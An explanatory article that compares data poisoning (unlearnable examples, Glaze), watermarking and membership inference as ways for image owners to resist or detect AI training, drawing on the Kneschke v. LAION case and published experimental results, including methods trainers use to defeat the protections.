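# How poisoning, watermarking and membership inference serve different goals for dataset owners

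## Three things a dataset owner may want

AI models are trained on very large collections of examples, many of them taken from the public web. Photographers, writers and others whose work ends up in a training set can respond with three kinds of technique. With data poisoning, they change the work before publication so that training on it goes wrong. With watermarking, they hide a signal in the work that shows up later in the trained model. With membership inference, they leave the work unchanged and examine a finished model for signs that a given item was in its training set.

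In April 2023, Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found "heaps" of his photos in a dataset from LAION, a German non-profit whose image collections large companies use to train image generators, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them, and LAION replied that it had no copies of his photos, only a database of links. LAION built that database by downloading each picture, checking that it matched its caption, and keeping the caption and the web address but not the picture, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. It had downloaded the photo at issue in 2021, from a stock agency whose site forbade automated access. Two Hamburg courts ruled against Kneschke. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case in September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to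 Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The case is about the making of the dataset, and the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that it made no difference whether anyone later trained a model on the data. Poisoning, watermarking and membership inference address that later training.

A data owner in Kneschke's position might want any of three things. The first is to make the pictures useless to a trainer, meaning anyone who trains a model with or without permission. The second is to be able to prove later that a trainer used the pictures anyway. The third is to find out whether a trainer used them at all, if the owner only suspects it.

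To make the pictures useless, the owner turns them into unlearnable examples, which means altering them slightly so that a model trained on them gains little ability on normal data. To be able to prove use, the owner adds a mark and keeps the key, the secret random choice that fixes what the mark looks like. To find out about pictures that are already online, the owner runs membership inference on single items or dataset inference on the whole collection. (Some owners would rather damage the model, to make unlicensed scraping expensive. That is deterrent poisoning, and it has its own logic.)

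Proving that a dataset was used and finding out whether it was used are overlapping goals, since a mark that proves use also reveals it. *Rethinking Data Protection in the (Generative) Artificial Intelligence Era* (Li, Shao et al., 2025) groups watermarks and membership inference under "traceability" and puts unlearnable examples under "non-usability". *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) sorts methods by how much the owner changes the data: not at all to test for use, lightly to mark the data, and aggressively to block use. An owner cannot simply pursue all three goals at once, because a mark works only if the model learns something from the images, and unlearnable examples are designed to prevent that.

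### What training does

A model turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a model that sorts pictures into ten kinds gives ten probabilities for each picture, one per kind. The trainer uses these probabilities and the right answer to compute a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts that example. For this task, the trainer usually uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

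The trainer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the loss on that batch, adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch. In this way, language models learn to predict the next word of a text, and many image generators learn to remove noise that the trainer has added to training pictures.

All of this lowers the loss on the training set, but the trainer wants good performance on new data, which a low training loss doesn't guarantee. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) point out that any large enough network will eventually get every training example right, and that the hard part is doing well on other examples. Networks can even memorize a training set with random labels, which doesn't help them classify new pictures. Carlini and colleagues' running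 example is a model that trained on 25,000 small pictures and got 92% of new ones right. It did 8 percentage points better on the pictures it had trained on, although they had used the standard methods for keeping that gap small. A model with a large gap is called overfitted. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) use a threshold of ten points, which they consider permissive.

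Unlearnable examples are meant to make the gap between training and test performance as large as possible, so that a model fits the altered pictures but does badly on ordinary ones. Membership inference exploits whatever gap there is. Training lowers the loss on the training set, so an example with a low loss is, on average, more likely to come from it.

### Before release and after training

LAION downloaded the disputed photo in 2021, and Kneschke found his work in the dataset in 2023. Altering or marking his pictures then would not have changed the copy LAION had already downloaded. He could have replaced the files at their original addresses. Because LAION keeps links, a trainer who followed them afterwards would have fetched the new versions, but copies that other people had already made would have stayed the same.

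*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between a user who alters photos of themselves to throw off face recognition and the trainer of a recognition model. In each round, the user posts newly altered pictures, and the trainer adds them to a store that still holds everything from earlier rounds. The user can switch to a better method of altering at any time, but only for new pictures. The trainer chooses how to train after collecting the pictures, and can also wait for a better training method and apply it to the old ones. Waiting does the trainer little harm, because a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognize that person at 30. The user also gets no feedback, because the trainer's model is usually out of reach.

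Marks have the same timing problem. The owner has to choose the mark and store the key before releasing the pictures, and the mark has to survive whatever the trainer does to them. If someone later invents a better mark, the owner can add it only to pictures that haven't been published yet.

Testing comes after training, and the owner can run a test on data that nobody ever altered. It helps to have unpublished pictures of the same kind for comparison, because the trainer cannot have used them. An owner who has put everything online has none. If a trainer publishes a model's weights, the owner can keep a copy and try any test invented later. Carlini and colleagues warn that training methods which looked private under older tests might turn out to be vulnerable to a stronger one. The owner mostly loses the advantage of later tests if the trainer offers the model only as an online service,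 because the trainer can change or withdraw it at any time.

### How to tell whether it worked

Unlearnable examples are judged by how far they lower the trained model's accuracy on clean data, meaning data that nobody has altered. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues measured the equivalent for faces, using more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They picked one celebrity to play the user and altered 70% of that person's pictures, to represent the ones posted online. Then they counted how often the model misidentified the person in the remaining 30%, which were unaltered. They did this for 20 people and averaged the results. In a similar test on faces, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports 8% accuracy on the protected people, half the accuracy with an earlier method.

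An accuracy figure like 8% means little without the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on unaltered pictures, and the accuracy of guessing. With ten equally common kinds of picture, guessing gets about 10% right. If altering the training pictures lowers a model's accuracy from 92% to 10%, the trainer has gained nothing from them, but a drop to 80% still leaves a usable model. Researchers can make this comparison because they train the model themselves. A photographer normally cannot, and has to hope that the laboratory result carries over to a model somebody else trained in an unknown way.

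For a mark, the measure is a p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the trainer did not train the model on the owner's data. That assumption is called the null hypothesis, and the owner rejects it if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the owner tosses a coin for each of ten pictures, hides pattern A in the picture for heads and pattern B for tails, and keeps the list of tosses as the key. Later, the owner checks which pattern the model responds to more strongly for each picture. If the trainer never used the pictures, the model's response cannot depend on the coins, so it has a one-half chance of matching each toss.

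Ten agreements out of ten then have a chance of 1 in 1,024, a p-value of about 0.001. For nine agreements, the p-value is the chance of nine or more, which is 11 in 1,024, or about 0.011. For eight, it is 56 in 1,024, or about 0.055, which most people would consider too weak to support an accusation. People often misread these p-values as the probability that the trainer is innocent, but that probability also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the trainer had used the data.

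Membership inference gives each item a score, such as one that rises as the loss falls, and the tester declares an item "used" when its score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of unused items that pass, and the true positive rate is the share of used items that pass. A stricter threshold lowers both. AUC summarizes the test across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen used item scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0.

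Carlini and colleagues think that AUC and plain accuracy are poor measures of a membership inference test because they don't show whether it can identify any used items with confidence. For their model trained on 25,000 pictures, calling low-loss pictures "used" was right 60% of the time on an even mix of used and unused pictures. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no used pictures at all. This is because some pictures are easy, and the model does well on them whether or not they were in the training set. By contrast, a test that identifies one in a thousand used items with certainty and guesses about the rest would have an AUC barely above 0.5, but it would give the owner of that one item far better evidence. Carlini and colleagues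 therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate such as 0.1%, which has become the consensus according to Jebreel and colleagues.

Owners want the false positive rate so low because even a 1% rate can mislead them. If 1,000 owners each run a test with that rate on a model trained on none of their data, about 10 will get a false positive.

Add 100 owners whose data the trainer did use, and say the test catches 5 of them. There are now about 15 positives, and two thirds of them are wrong. Jebreel and colleagues give the general formula. If s is the share of tested items that the trainer really used, the share of positives that are correct is

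s × TPR / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR),

with TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. They want this to be at least 95%. In the example, a false positive rate of 0.1% brings the false alarms down to about one, and the test would then still have to catch 19 of the 100 to get there. The same thing happens to a single owner with 1,000 pictures who tests each separately at 1%. About ten will come out positive even if the trainer used none, and it would be a bad idea to send those ten to a lawyer.

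*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) treats a missed detection as worse than a false alarm for a copyright owner, because the owner wants a list of every picture the trainer may have infringed. On this view, a good test clears as many unused items as possible while missing almost none of the used ones. That seems right for a first list that the owner will check by other means, but it is wrong for a letter that accuses somebody.

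### What the owner can see, and how little the owner holds

Every one of these tests needs some access to the model. With white-box access, the owner can read the weights and so compute the loss on any item directly. With black-box access, the owner can only send the model inputs and see what it returns. If a classifier returns its probabilities, the owner can still compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of one of them. If a service returns only a label, a sentence or a picture, the owner has to work from cruder signs. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues left open whether tests that use only labels could succeed at low false positive rates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues use "black-box" differently, to describe a trainer who can run the tool that alters the pictures without knowing how it works inside.

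An owner's share of a training set can be tiny. Kneschke's suit concerns one photo, and Hogan Lovells' summary of the case, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, puts LAION's dataset at more than 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and captions. Even a large owner may hold only a small share. Evox Productions, a company that photographs cars, alleges that Stability AI, Runway AI and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its photos to train image generators, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. In a training set as large as LAION's dataset, 100,000 photos would be about one picture in 58,500. An owner with such a share cannot expect to spoil the whole model by altering the pictures, and any trace the pictures leave in the model is likely to be faint. Jebreel and colleagues cite studies in which membership inference barely beat guessing on large models trained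 on big, varied data.

An owner's share of the pictures of one subject can matter more than their share of the whole dataset. In the face recognition experiments, each celebrity was one person in 530, but the celebrity playing the user had altered every picture of their face that the trainer could get. A photographer who took most of the web's pictures of an obscure bridge is in a similar position for that bridge, while one who sells pictures of sunsets has taken a much smaller share of the sunset pictures available.

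## Making data useless for training

To make the pictures useless for training, the photographer of the bridge has to change them before posting them, without spoiling them for people. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do this for image classifiers and gave the method its name. In the paper's setup, the owner has their own pictures but not the rest of the training set, cannot interfere with the training, and can alter each picture only once. The owner can train a surrogate model to stand in for the trainer's unknown one.

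### Computing the noise

The owner adds a layer of noise, δ, to each picture x. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each between 0 and 255. Huang and colleagues let the noise change each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. They write this limit as 8/255 and take it from research on adversarial examples (pictures altered to fool a trained model), where researchers generally treat changes of this size as invisible. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photos, they allow 16/255. Each change is small, but the noise can alter every value at once, and even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

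The owner searches for noise that makes the surrogate's loss as small as possible, while training the surrogate to make the same loss small:

min over θ of the average over all pictures of [ min over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with no value of δ larger than 8/255 in either direction.

Here f is the surrogate, θ its weights, y the picture's label, such as "bird", and L the loss. Ordinary training has only the outer minimization. Huang and colleagues call this a min-min problem because the weights and the noise are both chosen to lower the loss.

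They solve it approximately, by switching back and forth between the weights and the noise. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photos of ten kinds of thing, they train the surrogate on ten batches of pictures with the current noise added. Then they hold the surrogate fixed and improve the noise with projected gradient descent. For each picture x′ as altered so far, they compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each color value would have to move to raise the loss, and take a small step the opposite way:

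x′ → clip( x′ − (0.8/255) × sign(gradient) ).

"Sign" means that every value moves up or down by the same amount, 0.8 of a color level. "Clip" means that any value more than 8 levels from the original is brought back to 8 levels away. After 20 steps on each picture, the surrogate trains on ten more batches. The process stops when the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered pictures.

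The bursts of training are deliberately short. A surrogate fully trained on the pictures would already have a low loss on them, so the noise could reduce it only slightly.

The owner can also compute one pattern for each class and add it to every picture in that class, so that all birds, for example, get the same noise. Huang and colleagues computed these patterns from a fifth of the training pictures and then added them to the full set. Computing the patterns took about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with 60% for noise made separately for each picture. The owner can also reuse the patterns on pictures added later. However, a trainer who gets hold of one original picture can subtract it from the altered version to find the pattern, then remove that pattern from the whole class. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, prefer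 separate noise for each picture for this reason.

### Training on nothing but altered pictures

Huang and colleagues altered all 50,000 training pictures, trained new models on them from scratch, and tested the models on unaltered pictures. ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, gets about 95% right after training on the originals. It got 19.93% after training on pictures with per-image noise and 16.42% with per-class noise. Random guessing would get 10%. They had used ResNet-18 to generate the noise, but the noise also lowered the accuracy of other networks. VGG-11, an older design, was the least affected, with 29.00% and 16.93%.

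On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 71% to 14.81% with per-image noise and 3.95% with per-class noise. Random guessing would get 1%, so the model trained with per-image noise had clearly learned something, and "unlearnable" is a bit strong for that version.

An owner may not have enough pictures to compute effective noise. To test this case, Huang and colleagues computed per-class noise on ImageNet and added it to CIFAR-10, matching the classes by appearance. Deer received the noise made for oxen, and horses received the noise made for zebras. Accuracy still fell to around 10%, although the models learned some useful features in the first pass through the data.

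Huang and colleagues explain that noise that helps a model during training keeps it from learning useful features because it leaves "nothing" to learn from the picture. With the cross-entropy loss, the size of the correction depends on how far the probability of the right label is from 1. If the model gives a picture of a bird a probability of 0.5 for "bird", the correction to its score for that label is proportional to 0.5, and at 0.99 it is proportional to 0.01. Once the noise has brought the probability close to 1, the picture barely changes the weights, so the model learns little about beaks and feathers.

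This explanation is incomplete, because the trainer's model is not the surrogate. It starts out unable to classify images, with or without noise, so it has to learn to use the noise before the noise can lower its loss. Yu and colleagues found that this is very easy. They trained a linear model, which can only add up weighted pixel values, to predict the labels from the noise alone. It fitted 100% of Huang's noise, compared with 49.9% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The noise is therefore a shortcut, like the grass that lets a model label a picture "cow" without detecting the cow. Yu and colleagues then generated simple random patterns, clustered by class, without any optimization. These worked about as well as the optimized noise and took seconds to make for ImageNet instead of dozens of hours.

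Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested the shortcut more directly in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. They computed noise with a linear surrogate, which took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about 27 minutes for Huang's method. They trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images, then added noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. The model predicted the noise's label 96% of the time, whatever the image showed.

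The owner can also do the reverse and add noise that raises the loss. The procedure is the same, with a plus sign in place of the minus, but the surrogate has usually already trained on clean pictures. Huang and colleagues found that this noise did not stop a model from learning when each picture had its own noise, which makes sense if a high loss means a large correction. They wrongly concluded that only their loss-lowering noise worked picture by picture. They had used 20 gradient steps, and *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* showed that loss-raising noise can work with 250.

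The noise works best when it pushes an image toward a particular wrong label. For example, the owner might alter a picture of a cat until a surrogate model classifies it as a frog, but keep the label "cat". A model trained on that picture learns to associate frog-like features with cats, which hurts its accuracy on real cats. When Liu and colleagues tested both methods under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, the targeted noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.11%, compared with 24.82% for Huang's noise.

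Some loss-raising methods push accuracy below random guessing, but Liu and colleagues don't count this as better protection, because a model that consistently mistakes one class for another has still learned to tell them apart and only mislabels them. They would prefer the model to perform as if it had been trained without the owner's images.

### Altering only part of the data

All of these results assume that the trainer has no clean pictures, which is almost never true outside a laboratory. Huang and colleagues therefore also altered only a random share of CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained the same network on just the clean pictures. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ordinary test pictures, in percent.

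| Share altered | Clean and per-image noise | Clean and per-class noise | Clean pictures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95 | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 94.38 | 94.24 | 93.75 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.99 | 92.56 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 91.10 | 89.77 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 87.23 | 84.30 |
| 100% | 19.93 | 16.42 | – |

A model trained on only the 10,000 clean pictures reached 84.30% accuracy. Adding the other 40,000, which made up 80% of the dataset, would have raised accuracy to 94.95% if they had been unaltered, a gain of more than 10 points. With the noise, they raised it by about 2.5 points, to 86.85%, so the noise removed roughly three quarters of the benefit of training on those pictures.

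With 20% of the pictures altered, the original versions of those 10,000 pictures would have added only 1.2 points of accuracy. The model still gained about half of that from the altered versions, although differences this small may be partly luck.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for all eight methods they tested. With 90% of the pictures altered, accuracy was still between 70% and 82%. They also offer an explanation. Let α be the share of altered pictures, η the size of a training step, and g_c and g_u the gradients of the loss on the clean and the altered pictures. One training step moves the weights by −η(αg_u + (1 − α)g_c), so the loss on the clean pictures changes by about

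−η [ α (g_c · g_u) + (1 − α) |g_c|² ].

If the two gradients are at right angles, their product g_c · g_u is zero, and the altered pictures neither help nor hinder training. The effect is the same as training on the clean pictures alone with steps multiplied by 1 − α.

Liu and colleagues checked the assumption that the gradients of clean pictures and their altered versions are at right angles. They measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For Huang's noise, it was 0.65 before training, fluctuated for a few passes and settled at about zero. For several other methods, it stayed close to 1 for the first two or three passes. These measurements came from models training only on altered pictures, not on a mixture. The assumption therefore looks fair for most of the training but poor for the beginning, when an altered picture still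 changes the weights much as a clean one would. That might be how a model still gains some of the pictures' training value.

Altering every picture of one subject works much better than altering a random share. Huang and colleagues altered every bird picture in the CIFAR-10 training set and left the other nine classes clean. With per-class noise, a model trained on the altered data misclassified almost all unaltered bird pictures. Per-image noise was less effective but still made the class unlearnable. The model did about as well as before on the other nine classes and did not start labeling other things as birds.

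"Unlearnable Examples" tested its method on WebFace, a dataset of photos of 10,575 people. It added noise to all the training photos of 50 of them, intended to keep a model from learning to recognize those people. The noise was computed on photos of 100 celebrities from a different dataset. A model trained on the altered WebFace recognized the 50 people in 16% of new, unaltered photos, and everyone else in 86%.

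The method worked less well against face verification, in which a system decides whether two photos show the same person instead of naming anyone. The model was slightly worse at this for the 50 protected people than for others, but still good. It had learned from the other 10,525 people how faces differ, and could apply that to a face it had never learned. Huang and colleagues could stop this only by altering the photos of everybody in the set. That lowered the AUC from 0.9975 to 0.5321, about the level of guessing. The AUC here is the chance that the model rates two photos of one person as more alike than photos of two different people. No owner can alter everybody's photos, so although a person can use this method to keep their name out of a classifier, it does little against a system that compares a camera picture with a photo on file.

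If a photographer took nearly all the pictures of a bridge, altering them could keep a classifier from learning that bridge. If other people's pictures of it are also online, the model will learn the bridge from those. Either way, the rest of the model doesn't get worse. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that unlearnable data degrades a model's performance on all inputs, but that is true only when the trainer has no other data.

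The photographer also doesn't find out whether anyone took the pictures. Liu and colleagues count the protection as successful if a model trained on a dataset with 70% protected pictures performs as if it had trained on the clean 30% alone. If the protection meets that standard perfectly, a model trained with the protected pictures performs the same as one trained without them.

An owner might test a model for the noise itself, and Huang and colleagues tried something close to this with per-class noise. They added the pattern of a randomly chosen wrong class to each clean test picture and counted how often the model answered with that class. For this to work about three times in four, their noise had to be in at least 80% of the training pictures, while loss-raising noise needed only 20%. So the noise that best hides a picture's content from the model is also a poor mark, at least at the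 shares of the training data that a real owner could hope for.

Some newer methods do weaken the rest of the model. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) move each picture toward pictures of other classes, so that the classes overlap and no classifier can separate them fully. This raises the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. Their model reached 91.16% accuracy when trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 92.51% when they added the other half with Huang's kind of noise, but fell to 69.68% when they added it with their own.

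That is a large drop, but half-and-half was a favorable mixture. Across all the mixtures they tried, their method reduced accuracy by only 8% more than Huang's on average. "Provably" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Their theorem guarantees that an estimate of the Bayes error will not go down, and for photos they compute that estimate from the features of one particular network. The guarantee does not cover how badly somebody else's model will do. An owner who uses this method is damaging the trainer's model as well as withholding data, which is closer to deterrent poisoning.

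### Glaze and the copying of styles

*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it from them. It lists versions of unlearnable examples for text, speech, music and video, but most of the methods it covers protect pictures from classifiers. An illustrator is more likely to worry about image generators, especially people using them to copy an artist's style.

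*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone can copy an artist's style by downloading a ready-made image generator and fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training briefly on a small set of new pictures. As few as 20 of the artist's works are enough, and the process takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The resulting model paints anything in that artist's style on request. The artist is in a stronger position than the photographer was, because the copier has sought out this artist's work, and it can make up the entire fine-tuning set.

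Glaze is a free program from the University of Chicago that alters artworks so that a model fine-tuned on them learns the wrong style. It relies on how image generators work. A feature extractor condenses each training picture into a shorter list of numbers, called its features. The generator learns to produce features that fit a caption, and a decoder turns those features into a picture.

Tools that protect faces from recognition also change a picture's features, but Shan and colleagues found that they didn't work against image generators, even when the changes were clearly visible. A face recognition model mainly keeps what identifies a person. A generator's features also have to capture objects, their positions and colors, so the tools spread the limited change they were allowed across all of these. To protect a style, an artist only needs to change the features related to style, but nobody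 can say exactly which those are, and they probably differ between styles.

Glaze gets around this in three steps. It starts by choosing a target style T for the artist. It compares the average features of the artist's work with those of more than a thousand other styles, such as Monet's impressionism, and picks one at random that is clearly different but not among the most distant quarter. Next, an existing image model repaints each artwork x in the target style, keeping the subject and the layout. Shan and colleagues write this repainted version as Ω(x, T). Finally, Glaze looks for a small alteration δ, which they call a cloak, that brings the features of the original close to those of the repainted version:

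min over δ of Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ), with |δ| < p.

Φ is the feature extractor and Dist measures the distance between two sets of features. Both pictures show the same scene and differ mainly in style, so the cloak mainly changes style. Glaze measures the size of the cloak with a score for how different two pictures look to people, whereas Huang and colleagues cap the change to each color value. The limit on this score, p, was 0.05 in the main experiments. Cloaking one artwork took 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and about 7 minutes on an ordinary processor.

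A model fine-tuned on cloaked works learns the wrong style from them. Its images show the right subjects, but in something like the target style or in an awkward mixture of that style and the artist's own, such as a realistic portrait with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest version of the most popular open generator. They used unpublished works by four living artists and paintings by 195 historical ones, and fine-tuned a separate model for each artist. They then showed working artists the imitations next to the originals and asked how well Glaze had protected the style. The share of answers that were "successful" or "very successful" was 4.6% without Glaze and 93.3% with it. As a cross-check, they used another model to sort the imitations by genre, and the share placed outside the artist's own genre rose from 2.4% without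 Glaze to 96.0% with it.

Glaze also worked when the copier had many unaltered pictures. With only a quarter of an artist's pictures cloaked, respondents still judged the protection successful in 87.2% of their answers. In the CIFAR-10 results, by contrast, noise on a quarter of the pictures would have little effect. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of output. A classifier's answer changes only when a shift in the features is big enough to move it into another class, while any shift in a generator's features changes the picture it produces.

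Part of the difference probably comes from how they measured success. Their judges were mostly professional artists, who look at style more closely than most people do and who also counted a simply bad imitation as a success. Several said they could spot the differences in imitations of unprotected work but doubted the public would. A customer who wants a cheap book cover may be happy with an imitation an artist would reject.

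Cloaking slightly changes the artist's picture. With the change limited to 0.05, more than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post the cloaked version. About a third would have accepted a limit of 0.2, where the changes are easy to see. According to the Glaze website, the changes show more on art with flat colors and smooth backgrounds. This puts cartoonists at a disadvantage.

Glaze helps well-known artists less, because copiers can use older works that they downloaded before it existed. Shan and colleagues released the program in March 2023 and counted more than 740,000 downloads by June. They have updated it several times since, including with version 2.1, which was meant to resist a new attack, and the current version is 2.2, according to Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. They have said from the start that it is not a permanent solution, and neither are unlearnable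 examples. For example, a trainer who starts with a model already trained to recognize birds can still teach it from the altered pictures, according to *When Priors Backfire* (2026).

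## Whether the protection survives a determined trainer

Unlearnable examples and Glaze both have to work against training methods that the owner has never seen. The owner can protect each picture only once, while the trainer can keep trying new methods on the same copy, as in Radiya-Dixit's game between a user and a trainer. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, add that a protection tool has to work for every artist who uses it, while a copier only has to defeat it for one. The tools are usually free to download, so a trainer can run them on any pictures and study as many before-and-after pairs as they like.

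### Testing against a trainer who adapts

An accuracy of 20% after ordinary training shows how well the protection works against a trainer who does nothing about the noise. But a trainer who checks the model on a few ordinary pictures and sees 20% where 95% is normal will look for the cause. A fair test therefore has to include trainers who know about the protection and choose their method to get around it. Hönig and colleagues take this rule from research on adversarial examples, where many published defenses passed their developers' tests but failed against attacks designed to break them.

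Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, compared several ways to get around the noise on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly after training on a set in which every picture was altered. "Robust noise" is a later variant of Huang's noise designed to withstand adversarial training, and "random patterns" are the ones Yu and colleagues made without optimization.

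| What the trainer does | Unaltered pictures | Huang's noise | Robust noise | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial training | – | 84.8 | 49.2 | 80.2 |
| Converts pictures to grayscale | 92.4 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 82.5 |
| Compresses pictures as JPEG files | 85.4 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| Cleans pictures with a diffusion model | – | 93.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 |

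An owner should look at the highest accuracy in each column, because that is what a determined trainer gets. The robust noise holds adversarial training down to 49.2%, but a trainer who converts the images to grayscale gets 92.8%, about the same as with grayscale images that have no noise. Presumably much of this noise consists of differences between the red, green and blue values, which grayscale conversion merges into one.

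Each method also needs its own baseline, because JPEG compression lowers accuracy to 85.4% even on unaltered pictures. For a trainer who compresses everything, the random patterns lower it by only about two more points.

A reviewer should also test the protection on different images and networks. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 review, tested six kinds of noise on three networks. One of them, a version of Huang's noise designed to transfer between training settings, held a ResNet-18 to 10.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the same network reached 56.16% with that noise and 63.42% without it. An owner who posts full-size photos would therefore learn very little from the CIFAR-10 result.

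### Training through the noise

In adversarial training, the trainer changes each picture in the most harmful way possible within a small limit, and trains the model to get the changed picture right:

min over θ of the average over all pictures of [ max over d of L(f(x′ + d), y) ], with no value of d larger than ε in either direction.

Here x′ is the picture the owner altered and d is the trainer's own change to it. Huang's method searches for the change that lowers the loss most, while the trainer searches for the change that raises it most. If the trainer's limit ε is at least as large as the owner's limit of 8/255, the trainer's search includes the original picture. The model then can't keep its loss low by relying on the owner's noise alone, because the trainer's change can cancel that noise.

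Adversarial training can overcome the protection even with a smaller perturbation limit. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, used a limit of 4/255. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 88.62% accuracy on pictures with Huang's noise and 88.23% on the originals, so the noise did not lower its accuracy. Adversarial training was slower, averaging about 5.3 hours across six networks compared with 0.7 hours for ordinary training. It was also less accurate than ordinary training on the originals, which gives a ResNet-18 92.41%.

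Dang and colleagues were looking for something better, and first tracked what a model learns from altered pictures over time. For about three passes through the data, accuracy rises on both the altered training pictures and ordinary test pictures. After that, training accuracy rises sharply and test accuracy collapses. The model first learns the pictures' content along with the noise, then settles on the noise.

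They also found that the damage starts in the early layers, those closest to the input. They moved half the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on clean pictures into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on altered pictures. Accuracy was higher when the frozen layers were the early ones. If the early layers pass on the noise, the later layers receive little other information.

Their method, staged training, uses both findings. After each pass, the trainer measures how tightly the model's internal representations of each class cluster, because models that learn the noise form tight clusters unusually early. If the measure exceeds a threshold, the trainer restores the weights from before that pass and slows learning, beginning with the early layers. The full version also randomly changes the pictures' colors during training and ends with fine-tuning.

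This raised the six networks' average accuracy on Huang's noise from 21.50% to 88.53%, and accuracy reached between 67% and 83% on six other kinds of noise. It worked less well on larger photos. On 100 ImageNet classes with Huang's noise, a ResNet-18 reached 40.54%, about half its accuracy with unaltered pictures.

When the owner protected only 80% of CIFAR-10 with Huang's noise, ordinary training reached 83.90% accuracy in this experiment and full staged training reached 92.86%, less than a point below what staged training achieved on unaltered data. The noise had removed most of the benefit of those pictures for ordinary training, and staged training recovered nearly all of it. But with the robust noise on 80% of the pictures, staged training did worse than ordinary training, at 78.92% against 84.65%, so a trainer has to try more than one method.

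Jiang and colleagues removed the protection from the pictures without changing the training. They add random noise to a protected picture until it drowns out the owner's noise, then use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove both. Too little random noise leaves some of the protection in place, and too much destroys the content, so they repeat the procedure several times with small amounts of noise. At each step, they also pull the result toward the protected picture. This works because the owner kept that picture nearly identical to the original so that people would still enjoy it.

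The diffusion model has to learn from unprotected pictures, but it doesn't need many, and they don't have to show the same things as the protected set. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 unlabeled pictures from the same ten classes, and a ResNet-18 trained on the cleaned set reached 93.1% accuracy. When they trained the diffusion model only on photos of house numbers, accuracy was still 89.3%, although the cleaned animals and vehicles looked blurrier. On CIFAR-100, switching to house numbers lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 52.9%. The owner can't prevent any of this, because the unprotected pictures belong to other people.

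### Starting from a pretrained model

Many trainers defeat the protection without trying, because they start from a model that has already trained on other pictures. In *When Priors Backfire*, Zhihao Li and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 further on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. With Huang's noise, it reached 61.82% accuracy, compared with about 16% for a network trained from scratch. With the noise meant to carry over between settings, it reached 82.72%, compared with 84.10% with unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, Huang's noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

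Their explanation is that a pretrained network relies less on the shortcut that the noise offers. It already responds to beaks and feathers, so it needs very little training to link them to the label "bird". Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones step by step, and accuracy fell each time. They also found that altered pictures moved a pretrained network's weights about as far during training as clean ones did, so the model still had something to learn despite the noise.

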